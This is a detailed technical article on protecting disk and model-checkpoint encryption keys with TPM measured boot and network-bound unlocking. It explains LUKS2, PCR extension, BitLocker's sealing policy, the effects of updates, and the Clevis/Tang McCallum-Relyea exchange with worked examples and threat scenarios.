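# Sealing disk and model-storage keys to measured boot state

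## Disk encryption, the TPM and the measurement of a boot

Disk encryption stores the contents of a drive as ciphertext and decrypts each block only when the operating system reads it. On a laptop, the owner types a passphrase at start-up and software turns it into a key. A server usually has no one at the keyboard when it restarts after a power cut or an overnight update, so something other than a person has to supply the key. This includes servers that store checkpoints, the saved weights of an AI model.

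Storing the key in a file next to the encrypted data would let the server restart on its own, but a thief who took the drive would also get the key. So the key has to come from somewhere else, either a security processor in the same machine or another machine on the network. According to Flatcar's *Setting up LUKS disk encryption*, a guide for a Linux distribution built for servers, the difficulty is unlocking the disk automatically while still keeping out an attacker who has the machine for a long time or can change what it runs. The usual approach is to release the key only if the machine has started the software its owner expects, which requires a trustworthy record of what it started.

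### What is on the disk

LUKS2 is the standard disk-encryption format on Linux. *LUKS2 On-Disk Format Specification* (Brož, 2022) describes a header, normally at the start of the device, followed by the encrypted data. A single volume key encrypts the data. The header stores only encrypted copies of this key, each in its own key slot and wrapped under a different secret, so a passphrase, a recovery key and a TPM can all open the same disk. An administrator can erase one slot without changing the data or the other slots. The reference implementation allows up to 32 slots.

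To open a slot, the software runs the passphrase and a random salt from the header through a deliberately slow function, Argon2 or PBKDF2, and uses the output to decrypt the slot. It then computes a digest of the recovered key and compares it with one stored in the header. If they differ, the passphrase was wrong. For automatic unlocking, the passphrase can be a long random string that nobody has to type, and the header can hold a token, a small record attached to a key slot with information on where to fetch that string.

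Anyone who holds the disk can read the LUKS2 header, edit its encryption parameters or replace it entirely. Brož states that the header's checksum detects only accidental corruption. In its ordinary configuration, LUKS2 therefore keeps data secret but gives no assurance that the disk in the machine is the one its owner put there.

A self-encrypting drive's controller encrypts everything it writes under a key that stays inside the drive. After power-up, the drive remains locked until the computer presents a credential. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that also writes the TPM standards, publishes specifications for such drives, including a class named Opal. An unattended server with a self-encrypting drive still has much the same problem, because it needs to get the credential from somewhere.

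### The TPM and its registers

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a small security processor with its own protected memory. Software can interact with it only through the commands defined in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). The standard is still under development, and the group's *TPM 2.0 Library* reached version 185 in March 2026.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip connected to the processor over a bus on the motherboard, while a firmware TPM is code that runs in a protected environment inside the processor package. Both provide the same functions (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023, *faulTPM*), but they are open to different physical attacks.

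For disk encryption, the TPM's useful function is sealing. The TPM encrypts a small secret under a key that only it holds, and later decrypts the secret only if stated conditions are met. It condenses these conditions into a single hash, called the policy. The sealed secret can be stored where anyone can read it, such as in the LUKS2 header, because no other TPM can decrypt it. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes this as a widespread way to harden disk encryption, with the option of also tying the key to the machine's state.

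The state of the machine, for this purpose, means the contents of the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs. A typical TPM has 24. Each holds one hash value, which Osborn and Challener (2013) give as 20 bytes for the older TPM 1.2; with SHA-256, the usual choice now, it is 32. Software cannot write a value into a PCR. It can only send the TPM a register number and a measurement, meaning the hash of some piece of code or configuration. The TPM then performs an "extend":

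new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero, the boot loader has hash *a* and the kernel has hash *b*. Measuring the loader and then the kernel gives

H( H(0 || *a*) || *b* )

whereas measuring the kernel and then the loader gives

H( H(0 || *b*) || *a* )

These two numbers are unrelated, although both were computed from the same two programs. The final value represents one particular sequence of measurements, and changing any item changes every value after it.

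Now suppose an attacker has altered the boot loader, so that its hash is *a′* and the register holds H(0 || *a′*). To get back to the approved value H(0 || *a*), the attacker would need to find some *x* for which

H( H(0 || *a′*) || *x* ) = H(0 || *a*)

There is no known practical way to find such an *x* with SHA-256, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Planas (2025), in *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption*, notes that it is easy to calculate the value that a known boot will produce but infeasible to force a chosen value into the register. The attacker also cannot wipe the register from software and start again, because the PCRs that describe the boot return to their starting values only when the whole platform resets.

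A matching PCR value doesn't prove that the approved programs ran, because a PCR records only the measurements that reached the TPM. If hostile code were the first to use the TPM after a reset, it could send *a* and then *b* without running either program, and the register would end up with the approved value. The measurements can therefore be trusted only if the first code that runs after a reset can be trusted. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires that only the manufacturer be able to change this code. If this code fails to start the TPM, the specification requires the firmware to take steps such as cutting off access to the TPM or rebooting, since later code might otherwise start the TPM and send it false measurements.

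A bare hash also does little to help an administrator find out why a value has changed, so the firmware keeps an event log that lists and describes each measurement. A checker can start from the register's initial value, repeat every extend in the log and compare the result with the actual PCR. The two will not match if someone has deleted, added or reordered an entry. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* stresses that the log should not be trusted until it has been checked against the PCRs and found to match.

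A TPM that unseals a key compares PCR values and does not use the log, so someone has to know the acceptable values in advance. A remote service that receives both the PCRs and the log can check each entry separately. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists the PCRs that each Linux component uses, makes the same distinction between forward-looking uses, such as sealing, and backward-looking ones. It warns that a PCR meant for sealing should not contain anything unpredictable.

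### One boot, from firmware to root disk

On a typical Linux server, the firmware starts a boot loader, the boot loader starts the kernel, and the kernel starts the initrd, a small temporary system whose main job here is to unlock the real root disk. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one into a PCR before running it. Six PCRs matter most for disk keys.

| PCR | What goes into it | When it changes |
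|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's firmware on the motherboard | Firmware updates |
| 2 | Firmware drivers from add-in cards | A card with such code is added, removed or updated |
| 4 | The boot loader, and other programs the firmware starts | Boot loader updates |
| 7 | Whether Secure Boot is on, and its certificates | Changes to that setting or the certificates |
| 11 | The contents of a unified kernel image, then markers of boot progress | A new image, and again at each marker |
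| 15 | A value derived from the disk's volume key, plus machine and file-system identifiers | A different disk or machine identity |

The firmware extends PCRs 0, 2 and 7, and measures the boot loader into PCR 4. Before handing control to the boot loader, it extends a fixed separator into PCRs 0 to 7. This marks the end of the firmware's measurements, so that nothing measured later can be mistaken for part of the firmware.

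The next measurements depend on how the distribution packages its kernel. The common boot loader GRUB measures the files it reads into PCR 9 and its commands into PCR 8. Those values can be hard to predict because they depend on how each machine is configured; Flatcar's guide says administrators have to observe them locally. The newer alternative is a unified kernel image (UKI), one signed file that contains the kernel, the initrd and the kernel command line. A small program at the front of the file measures each component into PCR 11. Since these measurements depend only on the file, whoever builds it can calculate them before any server boots it.

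systemd, the software that manages start-up on most Linux distributions, then adds to PCR 11 as the boot proceeds. It extends the register with the string "enter-initrd" when the initrd begins and "leave-initrd" when it ends, with further markers after that. So PCR 11 has one value while the initrd is unlocking the disk and a different one once the main system is running. A key sealed to the earlier value is out of reach for programs that start later, even though the kernel is the approved one.

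The initrd now obtains the secret, opens a key slot and unlocks the root disk. If an administrator has enabled the option, systemd then extends PCR 15 with an HMAC, a hash that takes a secret key as an input. It computes the HMAC from the volume key, the volume's name and its identifier, so nobody can produce the right value without knowing the volume key. PCR 15 then shows which encrypted disk the machine has opened, information the other five registers don't contain.

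Choosing which PCRs to seal against is a trade-off between identifying exact code and surviving updates. PCRs 0 and 4 do the former, so an ordinary update will lock the disk unless someone prepares for it. For this reason, the systemd manual generally advises against PCRs 0 and 2. PCR 7 survives most updates because it covers the certificates used to verify the code. Flatcar's guide correctly says that binding to PCR 7 alone does not offer much protection, since any program signed under the same certificates, including an old version with a known flaw, leaves PCR 7 with an acceptable value. The systemd manual recommends combining PCR 7 with PCR 11, which does identify the kernel and initrd, so the two documents disagree less than they seem to.

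### Secure Boot and measured boot

Secure Boot, which is distinct from measured boot, is a firmware feature that checks each program's signature or hash before running it. According to NSA (2019), the firmware blocks any program it cannot match to a trusted entry, even if the program is not known to be bad, but some machines skip these checks in "fast boot" mode.

Measured boot does not stop any software from running. The Trusted Computing Group's stated philosophy is that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. An altered kernel therefore starts normally, but it leaves different values in the PCRs. If the TPM sealed the disk key to the old values, it will not release the key, and the disk stays locked.

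Servers can use both, and have good reason to. The 2022 essay *Brave New Trusted Boot World* pointed out that on most popular Linux distributions, Secure Boot covered the boot loader and the kernel but not the initrd, which each machine generated locally and did not sign. Because the initrd handles the disk key, an attacker who could write to the boot partition could substitute an initrd that saved a copy of the key, and Secure Boot would let it run. Unified kernel images close this gap by signing the initrd together with the kernel and making its measurement predictable enough to seal keys against.

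### Four situations

How much any of this helps depends on what the attacker is able to do.

An attacker who pulls a drive out of a server, finds a discarded one, or copies a snapshot of one has the ciphertext and the header, but not the TPM. According to Flatcar's guide, even a policy under which the TPM always releases the secret is enough here, because the attacker has no access to that TPM. Sealing the key to PCR values adds no protection in this case.

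A thief who steals the whole server has both the drive and the TPM. If they switch the machine on, it boots its approved software, the PCRs match and the disk unlocks. To reach the data, the thief must then get past the login prompt, exploit a flaw in the operating system or attack the hardware physically. Sealing the key to the PCRs still prevents the thief from getting the key from the TPM by booting a different operating system.

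**A server altered and returned.** The attacker changes something, such as the firmware, the initrd or the disk, and returns the machine so that its owner will keep using it and the attacker can collect the key or the data later. Measured boot addresses this case more directly than any other, but it works only for measured components that the policy takes into account. A forged LUKS2 header, for example, does not change PCRs 0 to 7.

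**An intruder on a running server.** Disk encryption does not protect against an attacker who gets in over the network while the server is running, perhaps with a stolen password or through a vulnerable service. The disk is already unlocked, and the kernel decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, so an intruder with that permission can copy a checkpoint unencrypted. The TPM's protection of the key during boot does not prevent this. Protecting the data from this attacker requires access controls and monitoring of the live system.

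## 2004 to 2014: sealing a key to exact boot measurements

The first generation of TPMs, versions 1.1 and 1.2, could already seal a secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2003) specifies the commands for version 1.2. *BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) notes that these TPMs had at least 16 PCRs and that disk keys became a common use for sealing.

Each sealed secret had one list of PCRs, one set of expected values and an optional password, so an administrator who wanted to allow either of two kernels had to seal the secret twice. Sealing also relied on the assumption that PCRs return to their starting values only when the whole machine resets. According to an account quoted in *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025), this assumption failed for some version 1.1 chips as early as July 2004.

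### BitLocker's keys

Sealing reached mass use through BitLocker, the disk encryption that Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007. *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption*, a study by the security company SCRT, shows that BitLocker's keys are stored in encrypted form on the drive, not in the TPM as people often assume. One key encrypts the data, and a 256-bit volume master key encrypts that key. The drive's metadata holds several encrypted copies of the master key, each with its own "key protector", much as LUKS2 has key slots. The machine that SCRT examined had two protectors, the TPM and a numerical recovery password.

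Users needed a recovery password from the start. According to Microsoft's policy text for Vista and Windows 7, reproduced in Kapil Arya's *Configure TPM platform validation profile*, the TPM will not release the key if any validated boot component changes, and someone must then supply a recovery password or recovery key.

### From a fixed check to a policy

The Trusted Computing Group published the TPM 2.0 command set in October 2013 and revised it a year later. In TPM 2.0, a sealed object carries a single hash, the policy digest, instead of a fixed list of PCR values. To use the object, software opens a policy session, whose own digest starts at zero, and runs a series of policy commands. Each command tests or records a condition and hashes it into the session's digest, as an extend does to a PCR. The TPM unseals the secret only if the session's final digest matches the object's policy digest.

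SCRT recorded the commands that BitLocker sends when a user turns it on. BitLocker reads PCR 7 and opens a trial session, in which the TPM calculates the digest that a series of policy commands would produce. The TPM checks nothing in this session and cannot use it to unseal anything. BitLocker needs a trial session because Windows is already running, so the PCRs no longer hold the values expected at the unlocking step of the next boot. BitLocker supplies those expected values and reads back the policy digest.

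BitLocker then has the TPM create a sealed object containing the volume master key and this policy digest. The TPM encrypts the object under its storage root key, which never leaves the TPM. BitLocker writes the object's public part and encrypted private part to the drive, together with the list of PCRs and a hash of their expected values.

At the next boot, the Windows boot manager gets the key back in five steps:

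1. It loads the two parts of the sealed object into the TPM. A different TPM would fail here, because it has a different storage root key.
2. It starts a policy session, with a digest of zero.
3. It runs PolicyAuthValue, which brings the object's own password into the policy. With TPM-only unlock this password is empty.
4. It runs PolicyPCR, which brings in the PCR values.
5. It asks the TPM to unseal the object. The TPM compares the session's digest with the object's policy digest and returns the volume master key if they are equal.

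BitLocker can also require a PIN, which the TPM checks as part of this process. The TPM on SCRT's machine allowed 31 failed attempts before locking out further guesses, so even a six-digit PIN gives strong protection. An unattended server has nobody to type a PIN, so only PolicyPCR protects its key.

### One matching boot and one failing boot

For PolicyPCR, the Trusted Computing Group defines the new session digest as

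policyDigest_new = H(policyDigest_old || TPM_CC_PolicyPCR || pcrs || digestTPM)

Here TPM_CC_PolicyPCR is the command's fixed code number, *pcrs* is the list of selected registers, and *digestTPM* is a hash the TPM computes over the current contents of those registers. A trial session uses the same formula, but the caller supplies that hash.

On SCRT's machine, BitLocker had selected PCRs 7 and 11. At the moment of unlocking, PCR 7 held a value beginning 683b9c82 and PCR 11 was still all zeros. The TPM therefore computed

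digestTPM = SHA-256(683b9c82… || 00000000…) = 5f48d1f5…

BitLocker gave the trial session the same value, 5f48d1f5…, when it sealed the key. Because every input to the formula is unchanged, the current session's digest equals the object's policy digest, and the TPM returns the key.

SCRT also started the machine through a modified boot loader, with Secure Boot turned off, to record the TPM traffic. Those changes altered the value of PCR 7, so digestTPM was no longer 5f48d1f5… and did not match the expected hash that the boot manager had sent with the PolicyPCR command. The TPM returned an error and left the session's digest unchanged, and the boot manager never reached the unseal step.

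An attacker who controls the boot loader can send different commands, but the digest formula leaves few that could unseal the key. If the attacker omits the expected hash, PolicyPCR succeeds whatever the PCRs contain, but the TPM still hashes the real PCR values into the session's digest, so the unseal step fails. Selecting only registers that haven't changed also fails, because the list of registers is an input to the hash. The attacker also can't pass the check and then alter a PCR before unsealing, because the TPM records its count of PCR updates when PolicyPCR runs and rejects the session if the count has since changed.

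Policies can combine several such conditions. PolicyOR takes a list of digests and checks whether the session's current digest is among them. If it is, the TPM replaces the current digest with a hash of the whole list. An administrator can therefore seal a key once for two kernels, provided that the PCR values for both are known in advance:

policyDigest_new = H(0 || TPM_CC_PolicyOR || digest for kernel A || digest for kernel B)

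Either kernel leads to the same final digest. Another command, PolicyNV, compares a number with the contents of an NV index, a named slot in the TPM's permanent storage. PolicyAuthorize accepts any policy signed by a chosen key, and Linux developers later used it to approve new PCR values without resealing the key.

### Why BitLocker extends PCR 11

BitLocker seals to PCR 11 even though the register is empty when the boot manager requests the key. SCRT found out why by trying to unlock a disk from the Windows Recovery Environment, a repair system that starts through the same approved boot sequence as Windows. SCRT wrote a tool that sent the same commands as the boot manager, but PolicyPCR returned an error even though PCRs 7 and 11 held the same values as in a normal Windows session.

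When SCRT changed BitLocker's settings to use PCRs 0 to 3, the tool recovered the volume master key from the recovery environment, but it failed with every selection that included PCR 11. The boot manager unseals the key while PCR 11 is zero and then immediately extends the register, in this case to a value beginning 0fe6e8f2. From then on, the hash of PCRs 7 and 11 was e1ab6659…, which does not match the policy. SCRT tried to reset PCR 11 to zero from software, but the TPM rejected the command.

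PCR 11 thus prevents the TPM from releasing the key again once the boot manager has it. Suppose a thief has stolen a whole server and started its approved software. Without this protection, any later program with access to the TPM could request the key again, including a repair tool or a service that the thief has taken over. The protection forces the thief to find the key in the running system's memory or attack the hardware. On Linux, systemd's "leave-initrd" marker serves the same purpose.

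### Choosing which PCRs to trust

BitLocker uses PCRs 7 and 11 if it can rely on Secure Boot, and PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11 otherwise. It has used PCR 7 since at least Windows 8. Microsoft's *BitLocker Tpm And Recovery Password tests for AOAC devices with PCR 7* required PCRs 7 and 11 to stay the same across restarts, even if someone had plugged in a non-bootable USB device or docked the machine.

According to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*, the firmware should measure the following into PCR 7, in order: whether Secure Boot is on, the keys that control its settings, the list of trusted certificates and programs, the list of forbidden ones, and the trusted entry the firmware used to verify the boot software. PCR 7 therefore identifies who signed the boot manager but not its version, so an old, flawed version still passes unless the firmware's lists have changed.

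A substitute program changes the value of PCR 0, 2 or 4 even if it has a valid signature. On Linux, an administrator can also seal the key to PCR 9 or PCR 11, whichever covers the kernel.

| PCRs in the policy | What the TPM will release the key to | What locks the disk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 alone | Any boot software verified under the same Secure Boot entry, and programs that run after it | A change to Secure Boot's settings, keys or lists |
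| 7 and 11 on Windows | The same boot software, but only until it closes the lock | The same changes |
| 0, 2, 4 and 11 on Windows | One exact set of firmware, card drivers and boot manager, until the lock closes | An update to any of them |
| 0, 2, 4 and the kernel's PCR on Linux | One exact set that also includes the kernel | An update to any of them, including the kernel |

BitLocker does not use PCR 7 if the firmware loads a driver from an expansion card. Dell's *TPM PCR Validation Error causing BitLocker Recovery at Boot* describes this on a computer with an add-in graphics card, and it could also happen on a server with several accelerator or network cards. According to Microsoft's *Windows Server shows PCR7 configuration as "Binding not possible"*, BitLocker also does not use PCR 7 if the boot software has a signature under any certificate other than the one Microsoft uses for Windows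 itself.

Microsoft states that Windows is secure under either selection. That is reasonable for the choice of boot code, since exact hashes are the stricter test, but they cause problems when something needs an update.

### What happens after an update

A Linux server might have a disk key sealed to PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 9, where PCR 9 covers the kernel. If the server installs a new kernel and restarts, PCR 9 changes while PCRs 0, 2 and 4 keep their values. Because digestTPM is a single hash over all four registers, it changes too, so PolicyPCR fails and the key stays sealed.

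Starting the old kernel would unlock the disk again, since the update has not damaged the data or the sealed object. To continue with the new kernel, someone has to enter a recovery key, which opens a different key slot, and then seal the TPM's copy to the new PCR values. A firmware update can cause the same problem by changing PCR 0. In ArchWiki's *Talk:Systemd-cryptenroll* (2024), a user describes updating a laptop's firmware, finding that the TPM would no longer unlock the disk, and having to reinstall the system because they had not saved the recovery key.

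This is a nuisance on one laptop. If an operator has 2,000 servers bound to an exact kernel and patches them monthly without preparation, every server will stop at a recovery prompt each month. At five minutes per server, entering the keys would take about 167 hours a month. The operator would also need to keep 2,000 recovery keys where staff can reach them quickly, and anyone who stole them could open the disks without any TPM.

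Frequent false alarms also weaken the protection against tampering. The TPM cannot distinguish a PCR mismatch caused by a routine kernel update from one caused by a kernel altered by an attacker. Staff who enter recovery keys after every update may well do the same on a compromised server, giving the key to the attacker's software.

One way to avoid the prompts is to suspend protection during the update. Microsoft advises manufacturers to suspend BitLocker, apply the firmware update, restart and then resume BitLocker. For a machine bound to PCR 7, this is necessary only if the update changes the Secure Boot policy. XMG's *Understanding BitLocker (and how to deal with it before BIOS updates)*, a PC maker's support page, explains that suspension places an unprotected key on an unencrypted part of the drive, so that Windows can start whatever the firmware's state. While protection is suspended,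 anyone who steals the drive can read its data. Microsoft therefore advises keeping the suspension short, but a script that suspends protection across a fleet and fails before resuming it could leave many drives readable.

The other common response is to bind to fewer PCRs. Removing a PCR makes BitLocker less sensitive to changes, whether malicious or authorized, according to the policy text in Kapil Arya's *Configure TPM platform validation profile for native UEFI firmware configurations*. Replacing PCRs 0, 2 and 4 with PCR 7 lets most updates through without a prompt but makes the check looser.

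Even PCR 7 changes occasionally. Microsoft has been moving machines to a boot manager signed under a 2023 certificate because its older Secure Boot certificates began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5082063(OS Build 26100.32690)* (2026), the notes for a Windows Server 2025 update, warned that some servers would require a recovery key at the first restart. On these servers, an administrator's policy forced BitLocker to use PCR 7 even though Windows reported that binding to it was not possible. The servers also trusted the 2023 certificate but had not yet switched to the new boot manager.

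In June 2026, Microsoft fixed the problem by preventing servers with this policy from installing the new boot manager. These servers no longer prompt for a recovery key, but they lack the newer Secure Boot protections until an administrator removes the policy or suspends BitLocker for the installation.

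## 2015 to 2020: unlocking disks over the network with Clevis and Tang

A key sealed in a server's TPM stays with the server, so a thief who takes the whole machine also takes everything needed to unlock its disk. In 2015, engineers at Red Hat began work on a system in which another machine on the owner's network would hold part of what was needed, so a server could unlock its disk only while it could reach that machine.

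Work on Clevis and Tang started from the problem of a disk that fails while it holds sensitive data, described on FreeIPA's design page *Network Bound Disk Encryption*. The owner can't wipe the broken disk, and company policy forbids handing the data to whoever does the warranty repair. Encrypting every disk solves this, but each server then needs its own key at every restart. According to *Network-Based LUKS Volume Decryption with Tang* (Atkisson, 2016), administrators had been choosing between entering the key through a remote console at each boot and leaving it in an unprotected file. The first is impractical for more than a handful of servers, and the second defeats the purpose of encryption.

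### Key escrow and Deo

Another option was key escrow, in which a server on the network stores every machine's disk key and sends it back on request. latchset's *Tang*, the documentation for the software that eventually came out of this work, explains why the engineers wanted something else. An escrow server holds live keys, so its owner has to back it up and guard the backups as carefully as the server. The keys travel over the network, so the connection needs TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS software has had serious flaws, such as Heartbleed in 2014, which let outsiders read a server's memory. The server also has to authenticate its clients, or anyone on the network could fetch any key. This often means issuing and managing an X.509 certificate for every machine.

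Escrow does have advantages, and McCallum, the Red Hat engineer who led the work, lists access control and auditing among them in the 2015 talk *Network Bound Encryption for Data-at-Rest Protection*. An escrow server can identify the machine making a request and refuse the request.

The first attempt at a replacement was Deo, which began in February 2015. *Automatic decryption of TLS private keys with Deo* (Tweedale, 2015) describes how the client fetched the server's public key, encrypted its disk key with it and stored the result locally. At the next restart, the client sent this ciphertext to the server over TLS, and the server decrypted it and returned the disk key. Unlike an escrow server, a Deo server stored no client keys between requests. According to the documentation of *Deo*, a client could also encrypt its key to several servers, any one of which could then decrypt it.

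But the server still obtained the disk key every time a machine restarted. An intruder on the server could collect these keys and still use them to open disks after being removed from the server. Deo was also difficult to set up because it needed one certificate for TLS and another for encrypting the secrets.

On 8 September 2015, McCallum asked a cryptography mailing list to review a method for hiding the key from the server (McCallum 2015, *Elgamal Variant*). Robert Relyea replied that anyone who obtained the client's stored values could use the server to decrypt them, and wondered whether the client could recover its key while revealing even less. Less than six hours after the first post, Relyea proposed a way to do this, which McCallum quoted in a later reply. The method became known as the McCallum-Relyea exchange.

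By December 2015, the engineers had split the project into Tang, the server, and Clevis, the client. Tweedale wrote "Deo is dead. Long live Tang" when announcing the change in *Introduction to Tang and Clevis* in February 2016.

### The McCallum-Relyea exchange

The exchange relies on arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result is hard. The example below uses the base g = 5 and works modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 5 produce all 22 non-zero remainders. Capital letters stand for secret exponents, and the matching small letters stand for the public values computed from them.

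Provisioning happens once, when an administrator binds a disk to a Tang server:

1. The server picks a secret S and publishes s = g^S.
2. The client picks a secret C and computes c = g^C.
3. The client computes K = s^C and uses it as an encryption key.
4. The client keeps s and c, and discards C and K.

The first three steps are half of a Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a standard way for two parties to arrive at the same secret. Normally the client would send c to the server, which could then compute the same K, because c^S = g^(CS) = s^C. Here the client keeps c to itself. Once it has discarded C, it can no longer compute K as s^C, and the only other way, c^S, requires the server's secret, S.

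The simplest way to get K back would be to send c to the server and receive c^S in return. Scherf's *Securing Automated Decryption* explains why this is insecure. The reply is K itself, so the server and anyone listening on the network get it. A listener who has seen c can also send it to the server later and get K again.

The McCallum-Relyea exchange avoids this by blinding c, which means combining it with a random value that the client can later remove. Recovery happens at every restart:

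1. The client picks a fresh secret E and computes e = g^E.
2. It sends the server x = ce.
3. The server returns y = x^S.
4. The client computes K = y / s^E.

The last step works because the server raises both factors of x to the power S:

y = (ce)^S = c^S · e^S = K · g^(ES)

The client can't compute c^S on its own, but it knows E and s, so it can compute the other factor:

s^E = g^(SE)

Dividing y by this value leaves K. With S = 6, C = 15 and E = 3, the whole exchange looks like this:

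| Stage | Who computes it | Calculation modulo 23 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Server | s = 5^6 | 8 |
| Provisioning | Client | c = 5^15 | 19 |
| Provisioning | Client | K = 8^15 | 2 |
| Recovery | Client | e = 5^3 | 10 |
| Recovery | Client | x = 19 × 10 | 6 |
| Recovery | Server | y = 6^6 | 12 |
| Recovery | Client | s^E = 8^3 | 6 |
| Recovery | Client | K = 12 / 6 | 2 |

(With numbers this small, x and s^E both happen to be 6.) Tang uses elliptic curves instead of remainders, and its documentation writes the multiplication and division steps above as addition and subtraction.

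Red Hat's *NBDE (Network-Bound Disk Encryption) Technology* explains that Clevis generates a random passphrase, adds it to the disk as an ordinary LUKS key and encrypts the passphrase, rather than the disk itself, with K. On a LUKS2 disk, Clevis stores the encrypted passphrase in a header token. At a restart, Clevis uses K to decrypt the passphrase, which then opens its key slot in the usual way.

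### Why neither the server nor an eavesdropper learns K

In the example, the server receives x = 6. It has S and could compute K from c, but any value of c could have produced this x. If c had been 5 instead of 19, an e of 15 would have produced the same message, since 5 × 15 = 75 and 75 leaves a remainder of 6. K would then have been 8 instead of 2. For each of the 22 possible values of c, exactly one e produces this x. Because the client picks e at random, x gives the server no information about c.

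An eavesdropper sees x = 6 and y = 12, and can download s = 8 from the server. The reply doesn't help, because the server would have returned 12 for any c and e whose product is 6. The messages also change randomly with each restart, so their contents don't identify the machine, although the server still receives a network address.

The exchange does not need TLS because its messages contain nothing confidential, and an attacker who alters y in transit only causes the client to compute a wrong K, which leaves the disk locked. *Network-Bound Disk Encryption (NBDE)*, in Red Hat's OpenShift documentation, says that encrypting the traffic brings no significant security advantage and adds the risk that a certificate problem will stop a server from booting. It also notes that anyone able to monitor the traffic can already contact Tang directly.

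Someone who has recorded the traffic and later steals the disk also has c, which is stored in the disk's header. This attacker can compute e = x / c, but still needs the exponent E to get s^E. With the numbers above, the attacker finds E on the third guess. On a properly chosen elliptic curve, no known method of finding E is practical on an ordinary computer.

That argument assumes that E is unpredictable. McCallum pointed out on the mailing list that the client supplies the randomness, and the server cannot detect a client that does this badly. A machine that has just started may have gathered little randomness. An eavesdropper who could guess E could divide y by s^E to get K, then open the disk whenever they got hold of it.

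*Clevis and Tang* (Tweedale, 2020) lists quantum computing as a further caveat. A large enough quantum computer could work out C from the c in the header and then compute K = s^C. A thief with such a machine would not need recorded traffic or the Tang server, so a drive stolen today could become readable later. This risk matters more for data that will still be valuable in ten or twenty years than for most model checkpoints.

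### Trusting, replacing and revoking a server key

The client needs a genuine copy of s when an administrator first binds the disk. Tang publishes a list of its public keys, signed with its own signing key, but a false server could do the same. Clevis therefore displays a thumbprint, a short hash of the signing key, and the administrator decides whether to accept it. This is known as trust on first use. The client can then use the accepted key to check later lists.

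Suppose an attacker intercepts this first contact and substitutes their own public key, s′ = g^S′. The client then computes K = s′^C. If the attacker later obtains the disk, they can read c from its header and compute the same key, K = c^S′, without the real Tang server. The administrator can prevent this by comparing the thumbprint with one displayed on the Tang server itself, or by copying the public keys to the client separately. Automated installation makes it tempting to skip this step. Red Hat warns that leaving out any server's thumbprint when rebinding a cluster allows the same attack.

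Tang's keys also need replacing from time to time, and Red Hat describes three stages for this. First, the administrator generates new keys and hides the old ones, so that Tang stops advertising the old keys but still answers requests that use them. Next, every client binds its disk to the new keys. Finally, the administrator deletes the old keys. Deleting them too early leaves any client still bound to them unable to unlock its disk through that server, and a client with no other Tang server and no passphrase loses its data.

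Deletion is also the only way to revoke a stolen machine's access through Tang. Once the old S is gone, nobody can compute c^S for the stolen disk, even from inside the owner's network. But Tang can't revoke access for just one machine, because clients don't identify themselves to it. If one server out of 2,000 goes missing, the operator has to rebind the other 1,999 before deleting the key. In 2018, Scherf listed per-client revocation as a planned feature that would require clients to identify themselves and so give up their anonymity. Tang's documentation still describes clients as anonymous. Red Hat's *NBDE Tang Server Operator* describes a tool that automates key rotation and the deletion of hidden keys on the server side.

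Rotating keys gives less protection if the thief has the Tang server's private key. Rebinding changes the passphrase in one key slot, but not the volume key. Someone with that private key and an old copy of the disk's header can still recover the old passphrase, open the old key slot and get the volume key, which remains in use. If a compromise might have exposed a volume key, Red Hat recommends re-encrypting the whole disk or reinstalling the machine. Reinstalling takes longer but is easier to automate.

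### What Tang tests

Tang tests whether a machine can reach the server. It does not test what the machine booted or who it is.

Red Hat states that any node with network access to a Tang server can decrypt its own disks, or any other disks bound to the same server. A technician can therefore move a drive to another machine on the same network and read it there. An attacker who replaces a machine's initrd and returns the machine can also obtain the key, because the altered initrd can carry out the usual exchange with Tang and save a copy. Unlike Tang, the later services called key brokers check a machine's boot state before releasing a key.

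The mailing-list discussion shows why the designers did not add client authentication. Relyea suggested that the server answer only clients it recognized. McCallum replied that the client would then need to store another secret, and that storing it with the existing values would add no security because a thief would take them all together. Storing it somewhere safer would help, but so would moving the existing values there. This is a good argument about disk theft, but it does not cover revocation, because a server that recognized its clients could stop answering a stolen one.

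With Tang, who can unlock a disk depends on who can reach the Tang server over the network. Red Hat advises using firewalls to block access to Tang servers from guest networks and from network sockets in unsecured areas, and logging requests centrally so that staff can spot any that don't match a known restart. If a Tang server is in the same rack as the servers it unlocks, a thief may take both. In a cloud, a Tang server's private key and a client's header could end up on the same physical disk, so Red Hat's *Configuring automated unlocking of encrypted volumes by using policy-based decryption* recommends keeping the two physically separate.

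Red Hat's OpenShift documentation compares Tang with key escrow and with a TPM used on its own:

| | Key escrow | TPM without Clevis | Clevis and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects a single stolen disk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protects an entire stolen server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Server can restart without the network | No | Yes | No |
| Works without periodic rekeying | No | Yes | No |
| Key never crosses the network | No | Yes | Yes |

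The "No" for the TPM comes with a warning that a stolen node decrypts its own disks when the thief switches it on, so the thief can intercept the data. The same applies to a virtual machine with a virtual TPM.

The two "Yes" entries for a stolen server depend on where the server is. If it can still reach its Tang server, perhaps because the owner has exposed Tang to the internet, it will still unlock. An escrow server has the same problem until the owner withdraws the stolen machine's credentials. The comparison has no row for a server that someone has altered and put back, the case where Tang alone does worst.

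### Clevis and the TPM

Clevis also supports unlocking methods other than Tang. Each method is called a pin, and current pins include tang, tpm2 for a local TPM, pkcs11 for smart cards and similar devices, and sss, which combines other pins.

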